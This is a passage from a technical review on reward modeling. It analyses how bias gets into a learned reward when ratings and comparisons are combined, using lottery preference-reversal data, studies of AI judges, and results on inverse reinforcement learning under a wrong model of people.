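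Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on comparisons and ratings together by adding the average Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons to the average squared error for ratings, without weighting either. This amounts to a joint likelihood with unstated assumptions about noise. If there are as many rated replies as comparisons, the implied standard deviation of the rating noise, *σ*, is 0.71 rating points. With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated replies, as in one of their experiments, it is 0.5. The assumed noise therefore depends on the relative sizes of the datasets, not on how consistently people rate.

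Joint training nevertheless raised the RewardBench score based on predicted ratings from 66.0 to 79.9, with a 7-billion-parameter model and these two datasets. Zhang and colleagues' model has one output for comparisons and others for rated qualities such as correctness, all computed from the same internal representation, so the two kinds of answer do not have to share one reward. They do assume in their proofs that the outputs are positively correlated.

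Some newer methods loosen the assumptions about noise or the scale of answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model predict a distribution of quality for each reply, which allows for some replies being harder to judge than others. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution has the same Gumbel shape. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", and estimates the boundaries between grades together with the reward. Estimating them together predicted the grades with 38% less error than adding the boundaries to a finished reward model. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did not reduce performance, so the method seems to tolerate a fairly high rate of trembles.

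In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) use an explicit joint likelihood to compare finished chatbots, a task in which another language model often acts as the judge. They assume that each chatbot has a single ability, which affects both its wins in comparisons and its scores. They estimate the steps of the rating scale and the severity of each judge, but not a separate noise level for each kind of judgment. In their formulas, one extra unit of ability has the same effect on the log-odds of winning a comparison as on the log-odds of getting a score one step higher. An adjustable weight, which they set by hand at one half, controls the balance between the two sources.

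## Errors in the learned reward when systematic effects are treated as noise

Suppose people rate some kinds of reply too high, as they overprice long shots. A learner that uses the joint likelihood then treats this response-mode bias as noise, and more data will not remove the resulting error in the learned reward.

### How the bias gets into the reward

Suppose that choices depend only on the reward *r*(*x*), but that a rating of reply *x* is

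*y* = *r*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + noise,

where *b*(*x*) is a bias that differs from reply to reply. In a large sample, choices point to *r*(*x*), while ratings average *r*(*x*) + *b*(*x*). A model without *b*(*x*) treats these as two noisy measurements of the same number and averages them, weighting each by its information. If *w* is the share of the information that comes from ratings, the learned reward is

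(1 − *w*) × *r*(*x*) + *w* × [*r*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*) + *w* × *b*(*x*).

This is exact if both measurements have normal errors. With Bradley–Terry choices, *w* also depends on how much the two measurements conflict, but the result still lies between them. Choices between replies reveal only differences in reward, so the relevant error is *w* × [*b*(A) − *b*(B)], and a bias that raises every rating equally cancels out.

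Now suppose the developer collects a hundred times as many choices and ratings. Both kinds of information grow by the same factor, so *w* and the error stay the same. The variance of the estimate falls to a hundredth of what it was, so the learner assigns more certainty to the same wrong value.

Estimating the rating noise *σ* helps a little, because the learner can then attribute some of the conflict to noisy ratings. The fitted variance becomes *σ*² plus (1 − *w*)² times the average squared bias. Suppose that *σ* is really 1, that choices and ratings carry equal information at that noise level, and that ratings are two points too high for half the replies and two points too low for the rest. With *σ* fixed at 1, *w* is 0.5 and the learned rewards are off by one point. If the learner estimates *σ* but keeps the choice noise fixed, *σ* comes out at about 1.84, *w* falls to 0.23 and the error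 falls to 0.46 points. Raters who scored the same replies again would still show a spread of 1, so a fitted *σ* well above the spread of repeated ratings suggests bias.

### The long shot and the safe bet again

In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, choices implied average values of £6.55 for the long shot and £8.18 for the safe bet, while direct prices averaged £18.32 and £8.87. If a learner gives prices the same weight *w* for both bets, it estimates the long shot's value as £6.55 + £11.77*w* and the safe bet's as £8.18 + £0.69*w*.

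| Weight on prices | Long shot | Safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| 10% | £7.73 | £8.25 |
| 15% | £8.32 | £8.28 |
| 30% | £10.08 | £8.39 |
| 100% | £18.32 | £8.87 |

The order changes at 1.63/11.08, or 14.7%. Prices reach that weight even if choices are nearly six times as informative.

A learner could do better by estimating the noise separately for each bet, because people's repeated prices had an average standard deviation of £4.32 for the long shot and only £0.88 for the safe bet. Suppose choices give an estimate of each bet's value with a standard deviation of £1. With one price per bet, the long shot's price gets a weight of 5% and the safe bet's gets 56%, and the safe bet is still valued higher, at £8.57 against £7.15. But each additional price increases the weight on the long shot's average price, which is too high. After four prices, the safe bet leads by only 13p,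 and after five the long shot is ahead.

If prices were right and choices biased, the learner would undervalue the long shot instead. A value of £10.08 matches neither people's choices nor their prices.

### Do ratings and comparisons of replies conflict in one direction?

A high rate of disagreement between ratings and comparisons doesn't by itself show bias. If a judge puts a pair of replies in the wrong order 10% of the time when rating and 10% of the time when comparing, and the mistakes are independent, the two methods will disagree on 18% of pairs.

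Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo and paid annotators rate single replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5 and the annotators also compared replies in pairs, and could call two replies equal. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of GPT-3.5's 42,000 pairs and 59% of the annotators' 500. In most of these cases, one method gave a tie and the other did not. Reversals, where the higher-rated reply lost the comparison, made up 8.9% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 14.2% of the annotators'.

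Among pairs with a clear favorite in both modes, ratings and comparisons conflict 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% for the annotators. Independent mistakes could explain these figures if GPT-3.5 erred 26% of the time in each mode and the annotators 22%. The annotators were certainly noisy, since a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting some ties as half an agreement. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so part of the conflict is between people rather than modes.

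The reversals look balanced, at 7.8% and 6.4% for the annotators and 4.5% and 4.4% for GPT-3.5. This balance is uninformative because Bansal and colleagues sorted the pairs by which reply happened to come first. Lichtenstein and Slovic could see an imbalance because every pair had a safe bet and a long shot. With chatbot replies, a researcher first has to guess which feature corresponds to the big prize. Length doesn't seem to be that feature, because winners and losers of comparisons were about equally long and ratings did not rise steadily with length. According to the abstract, annotators gave denser replies higher ratings but favored accuracy in comparisons. In the paper's detailed example, however, the people comparing replies preferred the denser one and the raters rated it lower.

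Reversed pairs also had closer ratings than pairs on which the modes agreed. For the annotators, the average gap was 1.28 points on reversed pairs and 1.58 on the others. Noise would produce this difference, but so would a modest bias, because it can reverse only close pairs.

The second half of the study gives better evidence of bias. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new prompts, and human judges evaluated the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared replies, the comparison-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When they rated replies, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the rating-trained model.

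With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, the reversal was clearer. The rating-trained model did better under ratings (47.7% against 42.0%) and worse under comparisons (43.9% against 47.3%). The reversal also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the training method is not the cause. Independent mistakes should not carry over to new prompts in this way. Differences of a few points on 553 prompts could partly be luck, but the pattern suggests that each kind of feedback rewards something the other does not.

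Later studies of AI judges, language models that score or compare replies, mostly point to other causes. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of pairs, again counting ties. They attribute this mainly to the five-point scale, which gives the same score to replies of different quality. They cut the conflict to 14.9% by using a finer scale, averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and settling ties in a new way. Rounding to a five-point scale favors no particular kind of reply. The measure combines conflicts in both directions, so the remaining 14.9% could be noise or bias.

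*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) provides the clearest case of noise. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for replies A and B differed by 0.19 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36, and neither difference was significant. Yet both models picked winners when they had to compare the replies, and they often changed their verdicts on questions where the scores were almost equal.

### When a small modeling error does great harm

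Most research on wrong models of people concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from someone's actions. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational behavior damaged the learned reward far more than irrationality did when the learner modeled it correctly. In one example, a shortsighted person heads for the only reward near enough for her to notice, and the learner concludes that the reward farther away cannot be much bigger. However, the learner assumed a rationality parameter *β* of 10. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting *β* too high is especially harmful, so some of the damage may come from overconfidence.

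Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behavior and the model can make the learner infer a badly wrong reward. But their construction is adversarial, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

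The optimistic result requires behavior to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between real and assumed behavior, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds.

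Hong and colleagues consider the condition natural but give a counterexample. The Fechnerian model of risk aversion that Apesteguia and Ballester criticized is another counterexample, because in that model the chance of taking a gamble can rise again as risk aversion increases. The guarantee would therefore not cover a learner that used this model to infer someone's attitude to risk.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people steering a simulated moon lander, most of whom failed to allow properly for gravity. The error in the learned reward shrank steadily as the assumed model moved closer to these people's behavior. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the landing pad's position.

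*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates, given unlimited data. The model recovers the correct ranking of all policies (rules for how to act) if *β* is wrong, but not under any other error. It still identifies the best policies as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. These results come close to formally stating that noise is harmless and bias is not. However, the first requires the person's true *β* to be the same in every situation, so it would fail for someone who is noisier about long shots. The condition for the second cannot hold for both choices and prices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, since most people chose the safe bet and most priced the long shot higher.

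*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the errors can get. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. For any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, a tiny difference between real and assumed behavior can put the learned reward at a distance close to 1 from the true one. A slightly wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, where the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

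This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, but the two groups measure errors differently. If reply A is better by 0.01 and the learned reward rates B higher by 0.01, Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error. If these are the only two options, Skalse and Abate would count the two rewards as exact opposites, with a distance of 1. Hong and colleagues' measure seems more useful if mixing up two nearly equal replies does little harm. Skalse and Abate's worst cases also require a reward function that can take almost any form, and a wrong discount rate does not matter for a single choice between two replies. Their results are therefore more worrying for robots that learn from long demonstrations than for chatbots.

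The danger in prices for long shots is clear without either set of theorems, because that modeling error is not small. The average excess of £11.77 is 2.7 times the average spread of one person's repeated prices.

### Adding a bias term

The obvious repair is to add a bias term *b*(*x*) to the model, but to be useful it has to depend on a few features that the developer already suspects of causing bias. A single constant for each feedback mode is not enough, since lowering both prices by their average excess of £6.23 still leaves the long shot £9.45 ahead. The severity that Katoch and colleagues estimate for each judge is a constant of this kind. A term that can take any value for every item is too flexible. It can explain any set of ratings, so the ratings provide no information about the reward and the learner has to rely on choices alone.

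For lotteries, Lichtenstein and Slovic's anchoring explanation suggests that the price should exceed the lottery's value by a fixed fraction of the difference between that value and the top prize. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants priced five lotteries whose values can also be inferred from choices, although for three of the lotteries other people made the choices.

| Lottery | Value from choices | Average price | Excess as a share of the distance to the top prize |
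|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 | 27% |
| 30% chance of £40 | £7.22 | £15.74 | 26% |
| 80% chance of £40 | £25.12 | £29.02 | 26% |
| 70% chance of £15 | £8.64 | £9.76 | 18% |
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 | 18% |

The fraction varies far less than the excess, which ranges from £0.69 to £11.77. If a learner uses the 26% from the 30% chance of £40 to correct the prices of the £50 and £12 bets, it values them at £7.19 and £7.77, close to the values from choices and in the same order. This correction works for averages but would be less reliable for individuals, because people who price one bet of a pair high tend only weakly to price the other high.

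The correction also assumes that choices are right. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both a person's reward and biases from one dataset just by seeking the simplest joint explanation. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. For lotteries, fifty years of experiments point to the top prize as the source of bias, but the equivalent for chatbot replies is much less clear.

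### Testing on another mode, asking again, or using one mode

A developer can look for bias by training a reward model on one kind of feedback and testing it on another. Some failures are inevitable because both kinds are noisy. If noise were the only problem, the correlation between the values from the two kinds would be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same kind of feedback. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it would be about 0.69. A much lower correlation suggests bias. In Loomes and Pogrebna's data, for example, the difference between a person's prices for the two bets in a pair was stable from one pair to the other, but it was unrelated to the difference between the values inferred from her choices. The test doesn't show which kind of feedback to trust, though the items on which the two kinds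 conflict most may suggest features for a bias term.

Asking for the same rating again measures the noise directly, which makes this test possible. But repetition can backfire as a remedy for bias, as in the example with five prices. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve AI judges scored each reply ten times. Averaging would smooth out the changes in score caused by the random seed, but it would not spread out the scores, which bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to the replies that had lost a comparison.

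Using only one mode avoids the compromise between conflicting values, and Morone and Schmidt's advice to rely on choices supports doing so. It makes most sense when the mode resembles the system's eventual task, such as a chatbot picking the better of two drafts. But the reward then inherits whatever bias that mode has, and the developer can't detect it from the data. Testing the system with the same kind of feedback wouldn't help, since Bansal and colleagues' reward models each looked better when the judges used the mode that had trained them. Using only choices also loses information about how much better one reply is than another, which Whitfill and Slocum showed can matter.

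### When a model with only noise is good enough

Some biases turn into noise if the developer collects the data carefully. AI judges, for example, often favor whichever reply comes first. Suppose a judge would pick the better reply 73% of the time without this bias, but with it picks that reply 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the order is random, the judge picks the better reply 69% of the time overall. This makes the judge look slightly noisier than it is, but the better reply still ranks higher.

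Many inconsistencies also do little damage. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency in AI judges often matter least for recovering the ranking that people would give. A developer who only wants to rank chatbots may therefore do well enough with a noise-only model, even if the raw disagreement rates are high.

The risk is greater when a system searches for replies with a high learned reward, because it will also find replies with a high bias. Suppose it picks the best of many replies by learned reward, and that the true reward and the error *w* × *b*(*x*) are both normally distributed and uncorrelated. If the error's standard deviation is half the true reward's, the system gets 89% of the improvement it would get by selecting on the true reward. If the standard deviations are equal, it gets 71%. If they are equal and the correlation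 is −0.8, so that the bias mostly favors worse replies, it gets only 32%.

For two options, the learned order is right as long as *w* times the difference in bias is smaller than the difference in reward. The two lotteries differ by £11.08 in bias and only £1.63 in value, so the order is right only if *w*, the weight on prices, is below about 0.15. A system that searched a large set of lotteries for the highest learned value would do even worse, because the bias grows with the top prize and the search would keep selecting lotteries with large but very unlikely prizes.
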